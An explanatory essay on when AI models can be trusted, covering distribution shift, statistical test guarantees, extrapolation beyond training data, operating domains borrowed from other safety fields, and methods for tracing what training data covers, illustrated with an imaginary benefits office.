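# When an AI model can be trusted: research on the limits of its training data and on its reliability

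## Training data, generalisation and reliability

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. Engineers write a learning procedure, which adjusts the program until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished model then handles cases for which nobody wrote a rule. It can be right nearly every time on cases that resemble its examples and wrong far more often on others, while its answers look much the same in both situations. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and safety engineering look for ways to tell these situations apart, so that people know when they can rely on a model and when they should check its answers or not use it.

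*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. It also lists recent failures of systems that had looked capable in testing, including a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice.

An imaginary benefits office has a similar plan. It wants a language model, a model that reads and writes text, to answer claimants' questions about the rules on who qualifies, how savings count, and what to report and when. Every figure given for the office is invented.

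### How a language model learns, and why it always answers

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each successive token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more likely. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, credit this method with making high-quality text generation possible. After pre-training, the model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant by adjusting the weights again, using example answers, human ratings or rewards for answers that pass some check.

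Yang and colleagues describe a language model as a function from text to text, so it returns an output for any text it is given. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. No step compares the question with the training data. If a claimant asks the office's model about a winter supplement that the government introduced last month, the model will still produce a paragraph about it.

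A language model produces the words "I don't know", like any other text, only when its training has made them likely. Researchers call this kind of refusal abstention, and coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that as inputs grow less like the training data, neural networks' predictions tend to move towards a constant value, often close to the best guess a model could make without using the input. That may be a sensible default for a program that outputs probabilities, but it would be less sensible in a benefits office, where a claimant with unusual circumstances would get the same answer as a typical claimant.

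### What a test can guarantee

Generalisation means being right on cases that were not in the training data. To measure it, developers train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this practice the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

A test score predicts a model's performance in later use under one main assumption, that the test cases and the later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A distribution here is a population of cases, with each kind of case in its own proportion. The training distribution, which is the population that supplied the training data, can be different without violating this assumption.

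Under that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error can lie from the true one. Geometric Deep Learning's *Learning in High Dimension*, a set of lecture slides, gives it in this form, where N is the number of test cases and ε is the margin:

P( |measured error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²N)

Suppose the office tests its model on 1,000 questions and finds 900 answers correct. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for ε gives about 0.043. With that confidence, the model's true accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of 90%, between 85.7% and 94.3%. The margin would be 13.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 with 10,000, so reducing it tenfold requires a hundred times as many questions. These margins are wide because the inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is. For the 1,000-question test, a standard calculation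 that uses the observed 90% gives a margin of about 1.9 points.

The margin applies to the average over the whole mix of questions. If only 40 of the 1,000 came from self-employed claimants, the margin for that group alone is more than 21 points, and the model could serve them poorly and still score well overall.

The guarantee also requires that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model. If an office rewrites its instructions to the model twenty times and keeps the version that scores highest on the same 1,000 questions, it can no longer assume that the score is accurate. Nor can it if the test is contaminated, meaning that the questions or their answers were in the training data or available to the model during the test. Hardt reports a related criticism that researchers may, over time, fit their models to the quirks of public benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers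 compete, so that the scores misrepresent what the models can do.

### Three ways the cases can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a model and the cases on which people use it. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee under such a shift because it assumes that none has occurred.

The inputs may change while the right answer to each stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose 90% of the office's test questions were simple and 10% were complicated, and the model got 95% of the simple ones and 45% of the complicated ones right, for an overall score of 90%. After the launch, claimants find the simple answers on the website, so complicated questions grow to 40% of the total. Accuracy falls to 75%, a drop more than three times the Hoeffding margin, although the model is as accurate on each kind of question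 as before.

In label shift, the mix of labels, meaning the correct answers attached to cases, changes. Suppose the office also uses the model to sort incoming claims into eligible and ineligible. The model recognises 95% of the eligible claims but only 70% of the ineligible ones. When four claims in five are eligible, it sorts 90% of all claims correctly. If a publicity campaign then attracts more ineligible applicants, so that half of all claims are ineligible, it sorts only 82.5% correctly.

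Concept shift is a change in which answers are correct. Suppose Parliament lowers the savings limit in April. Claimants ask the same questions in the same words and proportions, but some answers that were correct in March are now wrong. If 8% of questions depend on the limit, accuracy can fall from 90% to 82% without any visible change in the questions. This may well be the most common kind of shift for an office that administers rules. In practice, the three kinds of shift often occur together, because a new rule also prompts new questions and new claims.

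### A bound on the error after a shift

How bad can the error get in the new setting? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answered this for models that make a yes-or-no decision. They describe each setting as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that assigns the right labels, and they call the old setting the source and the new one the target. With a chosen level of confidence, the following holds for every model in a given class:

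target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + sampling term + λ

| Term | Meaning | What it takes to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | The model's error rate in the old setting | Labelled cases from the old setting |
| Divergence | Twice the largest gap, between the two settings, in how often any two models of the class disagree with each other | Unlabelled inputs from both settings |
| Sampling term | An allowance for having only m inputs from each setting: 4 · √((2d · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m), where d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class of models is and 1 − δ is the confidence | Arithmetic, once d and m are known |
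| λ (lambda) | The lowest total error, old setting plus new, that any single model of the class can reach | Labelled cases from both settings, including the new one |

The paper starts with a simpler version of the bound, which counts every difference between the two sets of inputs. Nobody can estimate that quantity reliably from a finite sample, and it includes differences that could not affect any model's decisions. The divergence solves both problems by counting only the differences on which models of the class might disagree.

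It also suggests a practical procedure, which is to train a classifier to tell whether an unlabelled input came from the old setting or the new one. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence that this kind of classifier can detect is small.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, training models on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods and testing whether they could tell positive from negative reviews of clothing. The easier it was to distinguish a category's reviews from clothing reviews, the worse the model trained on that category did on clothing. The procedure ranked the categories usefully but did not predict error rates, and the researchers do not offer the bound for that purpose. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well over one half, which is about the error rate of random guessing. The sampling term, which the experiment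 left out, is even larger. With the paper's simple models (d = 1,601) and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each category, it is nearly 10 for 95% confidence, although the error cannot exceed 1.

The term λ matters most to the benefits office. In the example of the April change in the savings limit, we can treat each question as having a yes-or-no answer. The questions are identical before and after the change, so the divergence is zero, and a classifier trained to tell March from April would find no difference. But the right answer has flipped for 8% of the questions. Any fixed model must get those wrong in one month or the other, so λ is at least 8%, which nobody can discover from the questions alone.

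For product reviews, λ was small enough to ignore, because words of praise mean much the same for a novel and a deep fryer. Ben-David and colleagues point out that, in general, estimating λ requires labelled data from the target, and anyone with enough of that data would have little need to adapt a model from elsewhere. For the same reason, the office will still need staff to check a sample of answers against the rules now in force, however closely it monitors incoming questions.

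### What "within the training data" could mean

People often say that a model is safe to use within its training data and risky outside it. One way to define that boundary exactly is to represent each training case as a list of numbers, such as a claimant's age, income and savings. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. A new case lies inside the hull if some weighted average of training cases reproduces it exactly, which a computer can check. By this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

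Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that defining interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the training data is no use for predicting how well a model will do. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is some 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. A new point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in just one direction, and there are a great many directions.

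Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, because these have far more structure than random points. They ran images from ImageNet, a standard collection, through a trained neural network that condenses each picture into 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, about 90% of test images lay inside the convex hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Yet image classifiers perform very well on test images of this kind. The researchers conclude that test images normally fall outside the hull even when a model works well, so this does not indicate a problem.

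Test images from the same distribution as the training images can nearly all lie outside the convex hull of the training data, and the measured accuracy still carries over. This is because the guarantee behind ordinary testing depends on the images coming from the same distribution, not on their lying in the same region of space. The hull can also give false reassurance. If the training cases are all claimants in their twenties or sixties, a claimant of 45 may lie well inside the hull and resemble none of them.

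Xuenan Cao, a media scholar, and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, who works on the mathematics of deep learning, object to the argument that extrapolation is trivial because it is common. In *Clueless AI*, Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) describe a young, highly educated immigrant who applies for a car loan. The lender's model was trained on no profile like hers but scores her anyway, whereas a bank clerk might have passed the file to a colleague. They argue that many datasets have fewer than 100 features, so the high-dimensional result does not settle the matter for those datasets. They also argue that dropping the concept of extrapolation would deprive the people affected of information about how a machine judged them. They want models to report whether they extrapolated and in which respects, and they drafted a clause requiring this for Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act. The full paper, *Should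 Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022), adds that the check takes negligible computation.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. *Over-parameterization* (2022), also by Yousefzadeh, accepts that the test images in image classification fall outside the convex hull of the training data, and finds that classifying them requires significant extrapolation even in a space of 64 dimensions. It describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". The two sides disagree about whether it is useful to know how far and in what direction a model extrapolates, once knowing that it extrapolates is no longer informative.

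Cao and Yousefzadeh's case for reporting extrapolation is good for a loan form with twenty fields, because a loan officer can act on a report such as "Outside the range of past applicants, mainly because of her age and visa status". The case is weaker for a language model, whose inputs must be converted into lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers before any geometric test can be applied. A yes-or-no report would label nearly every question the benefits office received "extrapolated". *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" for any dataset with more dimensions than cases. Reporting distance and direction could still help, but only if answers get worse as the distance grows, which the office would have to establish using questions whose answers it knows.

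Most research on reliability uses a looser definition, in which an out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data contained rarely or not at all. This definition is vague about what counts as a kind. A question about a self-employed carer with a lodger might be a new kind of question or a combination of three familiar ones, and which it is depends partly on what the model has learned to combine. Each method for flagging unfamiliar inputs replaces that judgement with a measurable quantity.

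### Capability, reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Capability is what a model can do at its best, while reliability is how consistently it gives correct results under stated conditions. Two measures used to test language models show the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, and the attempts are independent, then over five attempts pass@k is above 99.99% while pass^k is 59%. Pass@k is useful to a researcher who can pick out the correct answer from several attempts, but pass^k matters more when five people each ask once and all need a correct answer.

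Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is behaving the same way each time a task is repeated, and robustness is still performing well when the wording or surroundings change. Predictability is whether the system can detect when it is likely to fail. It includes calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

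Their measures are meant to be independent of accuracy, so a model that quotes the same wrong savings limit every day counts as consistent. Yang and colleagues include accuracy in their definition of reliability. The office needs this broader definition, although separate scores would help it see what has gone wrong.

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the model that would justify relying on it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a willingness to rely on AI where there is risk and uncertainty, and distinguishes it from reliance, which is the decision or action itself. It cites a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality helped predict how much they trusted AI, although these traits have no bearing on whether the AI deserved that trust. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a statement from the Singapore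 Conference on AI, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness, because a system can consistently meet a specification that is wrong for its users.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a model is trustworthy only with respect to a contract, meaning a stated behaviour that it can maintain. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. If claimants trust the office's chatbot because the website looks professional, their trust is unwarranted, even if the answers happen to be good. To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring it before and after making the model worse or better. If people's trust does not change, it was not based on the model's performance.

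They also observe that a user who trusts a model to be correct needs to know which cases it gets right, not just that its average accuracy is high. A model that is 90% accurate and makes nearly all its mistakes on self-employed claimants is more useful to the office than an equally accurate one whose mistakes are scattered, because staff can take over the self-employed cases. When trust is based on a test, the test cases must match the cases in which people will rely on the model, which is the same-distribution assumption again. The office cannot judge that match until it has written down the tasks, inputs and conditions for which it means to use the model, known as the operating domain.

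## Stating what the model will be trusted to do

The office should write down its operating domain before it tests the model, because people who have already seen the results can redefine the job to fit whatever the model did well. The statement should specify the tasks, inputs and conditions, and how much error the office will tolerate.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They define failure to include more than wrong answers, so the office's chatbot fails if it quotes the right savings limit but reveals another claimant's details. They count it as a success when the chatbot recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to staff. A chatbot that passed every question to staff would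 never fail by this definition, so the office also needs to state a minimum coverage, meaning the share of questions the chatbot must answer itself.

### How older fields do it

Chemical regulators use computer models that predict a substance's properties, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure. *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out five conditions for considering such a model for regulatory use. The model should come with an exact definition of the property it predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of its performance and, if possible, an explanation of the chemistry behind its predictions. The domain of applicability is the range of chemical structures and predicted values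 within which the model has a given reliability.

Regulators then learned from experience that a valid model can still make unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors check each prediction as well as the model. Predictions for substances near the edge of the domain need closer scrutiny, and even well inside it a prediction is less reliable where the training data contained few similar substances. The framework also warns about models that search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm. When such a model predicts no effect, the molecule may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned. A benefits model could likewise leave out an exception to a rule because it never learned the exception, and the answer would still look complete.

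For automated vehicles, the equivalent is the operational design domain, which the British standards body BSI defines in its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) as the operating conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers must then demonstrate that the vehicle can drive safely within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If developers cannot demonstrate this, they may have to narrow the conditions. Detection would be the hard part for the benefits office, because its model would by default answer any question.

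The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft, summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires manufacturers to describe the design domain and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It sets no numerical performance requirements.

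Aerospace engineers rely on simulations of conditions they cannot fully test before a flight. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes a model's limits, beyond which it does not work correctly, from its domain of validation, the inputs for which engineers have found that its results agree well with the real system or an accepted substitute. If engineers have checked an airflow model against wind-tunnel tests at speeds up to 800 km/h, they may still run it for 900 km/h, but they must attach a warning to the result. NASA also requires guidance on when a model becomes obsolete because the real system has changed. For the benefits office, this would include the April change in the savings limit.

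| Field | Name for the domain | What the documents must contain | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical prediction | Applicability domain | The property predicted, the algorithm, the boundaries of the domain and the measured performance | Assessors disregard the prediction unless there is a valid justification, such as the impossibility of an experiment |
| Automated vehicles | Operational design domain | Geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic | The vehicle hands over control or reaches a safe state |
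| Aerospace simulation | Domain of validation | Intended use, acceptance criteria, assumptions, limits, permissible uses and the range of inputs validated | Engineers attach a warning that gives the limit exceeded, by how much, and the consequences for the result |

### Why the method fits a general-purpose language model badly

A chemical model predicts one property, whereas people use a language model for almost any task that involves text. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can feasibly evaluate the safety of a general model without a defined range of operation, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. The vehicle standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) treats the design domain of a vehicle at the highest level of automation as unlimited, since the vehicle can operate everywhere. A developer who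 offers a model for every kind of writing and question answering likewise sets no restrictions on its use.

Limits are also harder to set for text than for speed or temperature. The office can limit its model to "questions about savings", but a claimant may ask in one message how savings count and whether to challenge a decision in court. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that a model's capabilities depend on its instructions, connected tools and surrounding systems. It reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

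The model may also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that suppliers can update an AI model without the system owner's control, whereas traditional safety assurance is largely complete once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements. Pan and colleagues would have the office retest every part affected by a change to the model, its instructions or its tools, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

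Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain for each application of a model and assessing the risks within it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking a similar approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everyone. Assessing each application separately suits the benefits office, which has a single application in mind, but is less useful to the developer, who cannot write a domain for every customer.

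*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes a profile of a model's abilities that a developer could publish. Researchers rate the model on 18 abilities, rate a task on the demands it makes, and compare the two to predict whether the model will succeed. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, this method predicted success substantially better than the best alternative they tried, and beat average accuracy by an even wider margin. The predictions could suffer if the test tasks are much too easy or too hard for the model. Such a profile might help the office choose between models, though it would probably not show whether a model had the current savings limit.

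*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) is more sceptical. It calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical uses need simpler models or other solutions. The office could follow this advice for part of the work. It could answer some questions with a searchable table of current rates and limits, which would carry very little risk, and use the language model for those that need an explanation.

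### The benefits office's statement

The imaginary office expects 10,000 questions a month. Its statement might read:

- **Tasks:** explain the general rules on who qualifies, how savings count, and what to report and when. Staff, not the model, decide claims and calculate payments.
- **Inputs:** questions in English, typed on the office's website by claimants or people helping them, including questions about self-employment.
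- **Conditions:** one named version of the model, with fixed instructions and access to the rules now in force. Staff take over any question that the model passes on.
- **Tolerable error:** at most 1% of answers wrong in any way, and at most 0.1% that wrongly tell someone they do not qualify.

Even a small error rate can produce many wrong answers. If the model answers all 10,000 questions a month, an error rate of 1% means 100 wrong answers, and 0.1% means 10. The model that scored 90% in the office's earlier test would give 1,000. Verbal categories are less precise than percentages. Khlaaf's example of a risk assessment uses "occasional" for probabilities between one in a thousand and one in ten. Read as a rate per answer, that would cover 10 to 1,000 wrong answers a month.

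To choose its limits, the office has to decide how bad an error is. Suppose managers judge that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and count a question left to staff as zero. The net value of the model's answers is the number right minus three times the number wrong. If the model answers 10,000 questions a month, that is 9,000 − 3,000 = 6,000 at 90% accuracy and 9,600 at 99%. At 75% it is zero, so below that level the office would do better without the model.

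In general, if a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the model breaks even at an accuracy of c/(1 + c). The ratio of three, which gives 75%, is an average over very different mistakes. A claimant who is given the wrong reporting date may only need to send a form again, but one who is wrongly told they do not qualify may never claim. If managers set the ratio for that mistake at 19, the model needs 95% accuracy to break even on questions that risk it. The office's limits are stricter than either figure, because breaking even would still leave thousands of people with wrong answers.

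### How many test questions a claim needs

Take the strictest limit, that no more than 0.1% of answers wrongly tell someone they do not qualify. If the true rate of such failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With no failures in 300 tests, the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To say that the rate is below 0.1%, the office needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is 250 hours of work if staff take five minutes to check each answer. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that failures are rare, would require about 1.8 million tests for a margin of 0.1 percentage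 points.

If the model fails one of the 3,000 tests, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, and the office would need about 4,700 tests with no other failure to support its claim. The office should fix the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps adding tests until the result looks good, it will eventually pass some models that should fail. A good model can also be rejected. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure.

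The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose staff produce the 3,000 questions by taking 300 rules and wording a question about each in ten ways. A model that has learned a rule correctly will tend to get all ten right, so the later wordings add little information. A common approximation for the number of independent questions to which such a test is equivalent is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

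where m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 questions are worth about 545, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.55%, or 55 serious errors a month. With ρ = 1 they are worth only 300, and the limit is 1%. A test without failures cannot show what ρ is, because every result is the same. The cautious course is to count rules instead of questions.

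Adding test questions does not help if they leave out a kind of question the model will get in use. Suppose staff write the test themselves and leave out claimants with several complications at once, who send 20% of the real questions. If the model makes the serious error on 2% of those questions, it will make at least 40 such errors a month, four times the limit, even if it made none on the test.

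BSI (2023) uses a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions a vehicle may meet in deployment, some of which may lie outside its design domain. The office can learn about its own target operational domain by testing the model on a random sample of questions that claimants have already sent. But people may ask a chatbot different questions, so a trial in which staff check each answer before it goes out would provide better evidence.

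### What an average can hide

Suppose the office improves its model until 98% of answers are right, leaving 200 wrong answers a month. Self-employed claimants send 400 of the 10,000 questions. If the model gets 99.5% of everyone else's questions right, it makes 48 mistakes on those, and the other 152 mistakes are all in answers to the self-employed. Its accuracy for them is therefore 62%, below the break-even level of 75%. Because the office counts each wrong answer as cancelling three right ones, the model's answers to them have a net value of 248 − 456 = −208. Passing their questions to staff would raise the model's total net value from 9,200 to 9,408, although the model would answer fewer questions. The OECD describes the same trade-off in chemistry, where a narrower applicability domain generally allows better performance.

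As in the office's earlier test, a random sample would contain few questions from self-employed claimants, only about 120 out of 3,000. Even if none of those 120 answers contained the serious error, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 2.5%, 25 times the office's limit. To support the 0.1% claim for the self-employed alone, the office would need 3,000 of their questions, which would take a random sample of about 75,000. The office could use far fewer questions by sampling the group separately and then giving its results a weight of 4% when calculating the overall rate.

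Each additional group requires more testing. If the office wants 95% confidence that its claims about 20 groups are all true, the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of six, and every group needs twice as many questions. The office will have to choose which groups and topics to test this thoroughly, starting with those where a wrong answer does the most damage. For the rest, it can adapt a check from the OECD's framework, in which assessors look at how well a model predicted known results for the most similar substances. Staff could look up how the model did on the tested questions most similar to a new one, if they had recorded results by topic and type of claimant as well as the overall score.

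## Finding out what the training data covers

The office cannot test every topic thoroughly, so it would help to know how well the model's training data covered each of the office's rules. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models, because the developers do not publish the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models, and researchers have used open models like these to study how training data affects answers.

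### Searching an open corpus

A training corpus can run to trillions of tokens, too many to scan for each query, so search programs build an index first. The index in *Infini-gram* (2024) is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. The places where "savings limit" occurs are next to each other in the list, so the program finds them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable with a compressed index less than half the size of the text.

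*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's answer instead. The tool finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about five seconds. When OLMo wrote about the origin of Seattle's Space Needle, the tool found the same words on a web page, so a reader could check who had published it.

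Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the data may contain the same information in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of the tool on computer code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool did much worse than a rival method at finding the true source, because each changed name interrupted the matching text.

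The office will find exact search most useful for official names, because people rarely paraphrase them. If the name of the new winter supplement doesn't appear in the corpus, the model almost certainly didn't learn the supplement's rules from it.

### Estimating which documents affected an answer

To find out whether a document affected an answer, one could train the model again without it and compare the results. That would take a full training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the outcome from the model that already exists:

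influence of document z on answer q ≈ g(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) lists, for each weight, how fast the model's error in predicting the document changes as that weight changes. H, the Hessian, records how these rates change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would have differed if training had left the document out. g(q) then converts that difference into a change in the model's error on the answer. A large positive score means the model would have given the answer a lower probability without the document. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

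Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculated these scores for 5 million documents sampled from the pre-training data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 requiring simple mathematics, such as finding the slope between two points.

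For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared 7% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for mathematics tended to demonstrate a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, unlike when they retrieve facts.

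The researchers examined only a sample of the training data, so the missing answers might have been in documents outside it. However, the sample did contain answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

A more serious doubt is whether influence functions can find the text that taught a model a fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them on small models whose training data they controlled. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The first model learned 261 facts that the second did not, so the deleted sentences had probably taught it those facts. Yet across these facts, at most 26% of the sentences that influence functions ranked in the top ten contained both halves. With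 the most consistent version of the method, two-thirds of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one half, for example Paris but not France. Influence functions did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences for one construction contained that construction.

The rates may differ for larger models. Still, if influence functions often overlook the sentence that taught a fact, an answer's absence from the top documents is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out. This objection applies less to the documents that demonstrate a method, because they did appear among the top documents. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds support from a direct experiment. Training models on abstract procedures as well as ordinary text improved their performance on language, code and informal mathematics.

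If benefit rules work the same way, what counts as "covered by the training data" depends on the question. A model needs documents that state the current savings limit to answer a question about what the limit is. To work out whether a redundancy payment counts as savings, it may need only the rule and plenty of examples of people applying rules to cases, though only tests on unfamiliar cases can establish how well it applies the rule.

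### How often a fact appears

In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues reported that language models answer a question correctly more often when the names it involves appear together more often in the training data. This correlation could arise because common facts are easier. Two later experiments cited by Sindlinger and colleagues tested the cause by retraining models (Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026; Cohen and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers removed or anonymised the names, the models learned fewer of the facts.

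How often a fact appears in the training data only partly explains whether a model gets it right. In the Wikipedia experiment, the first model learned about 660 of the facts that appeared often enough to count. The second model was trained without the sentences that stated those facts, but it still got about 400 of them right. Some statements may have escaped the filter. Christoph and colleagues (2025) also saw models recall facts with no matching sentence in the data, and they attribute this to the models' tendency to give common answers and to transfer from related facts.

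This kind of guessing could do harm in the office. If a rarely claimed benefit has its own savings limit, the model may give the limit for the common benefits instead, and it will seem reliable wherever the two limits are equal. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes models' knowledge as solid on frequent topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. The office should therefore test rarely claimed benefits and recent changes more than their share of claimants' questions would suggest.

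### Testing whether a document was in secret data

When the training data is secret, outsiders have to infer its contents from the model. Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on than to other text, so the simplest test calculates the document's probability and compares it with a threshold. But some documents, such as a standard letter about a change of address, are so easy to predict that they get a high probability whether or not the model was trained on them. Better tests therefore compare the document's probability with the probability it gets from a reference model, a similar model trained without the document.

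Many early tests seemed to work because researchers compared old documents, which were in the training data, with newer ones that could not have been. A program can often separate such groups by topic and style without using the model.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by repeating a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with extra documents inserted. They paired documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly inserted one of each pair. Their reference was the Allen Institute's original model, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the insertions. No outside investigator would have such a good reference for a commercial model. Even so, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, their main test caught only 3.8% of those inserted once. If one in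 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false alarms. Without a reference model, the tests did little better than guessing.

A single document changes the weights very little, and later training overwrites much of the change. For documents inserted early in the stage, at most 21% of the initial effect remained at the end. Repetition makes documents much easier to detect. The test detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although the groups with repeated papers were small.

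Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, had already tried an approach that required much more computation, training more than 4,000 reference models. Under ordinary training conditions, a document from the training data scored higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also reports limited success on two families of open models.

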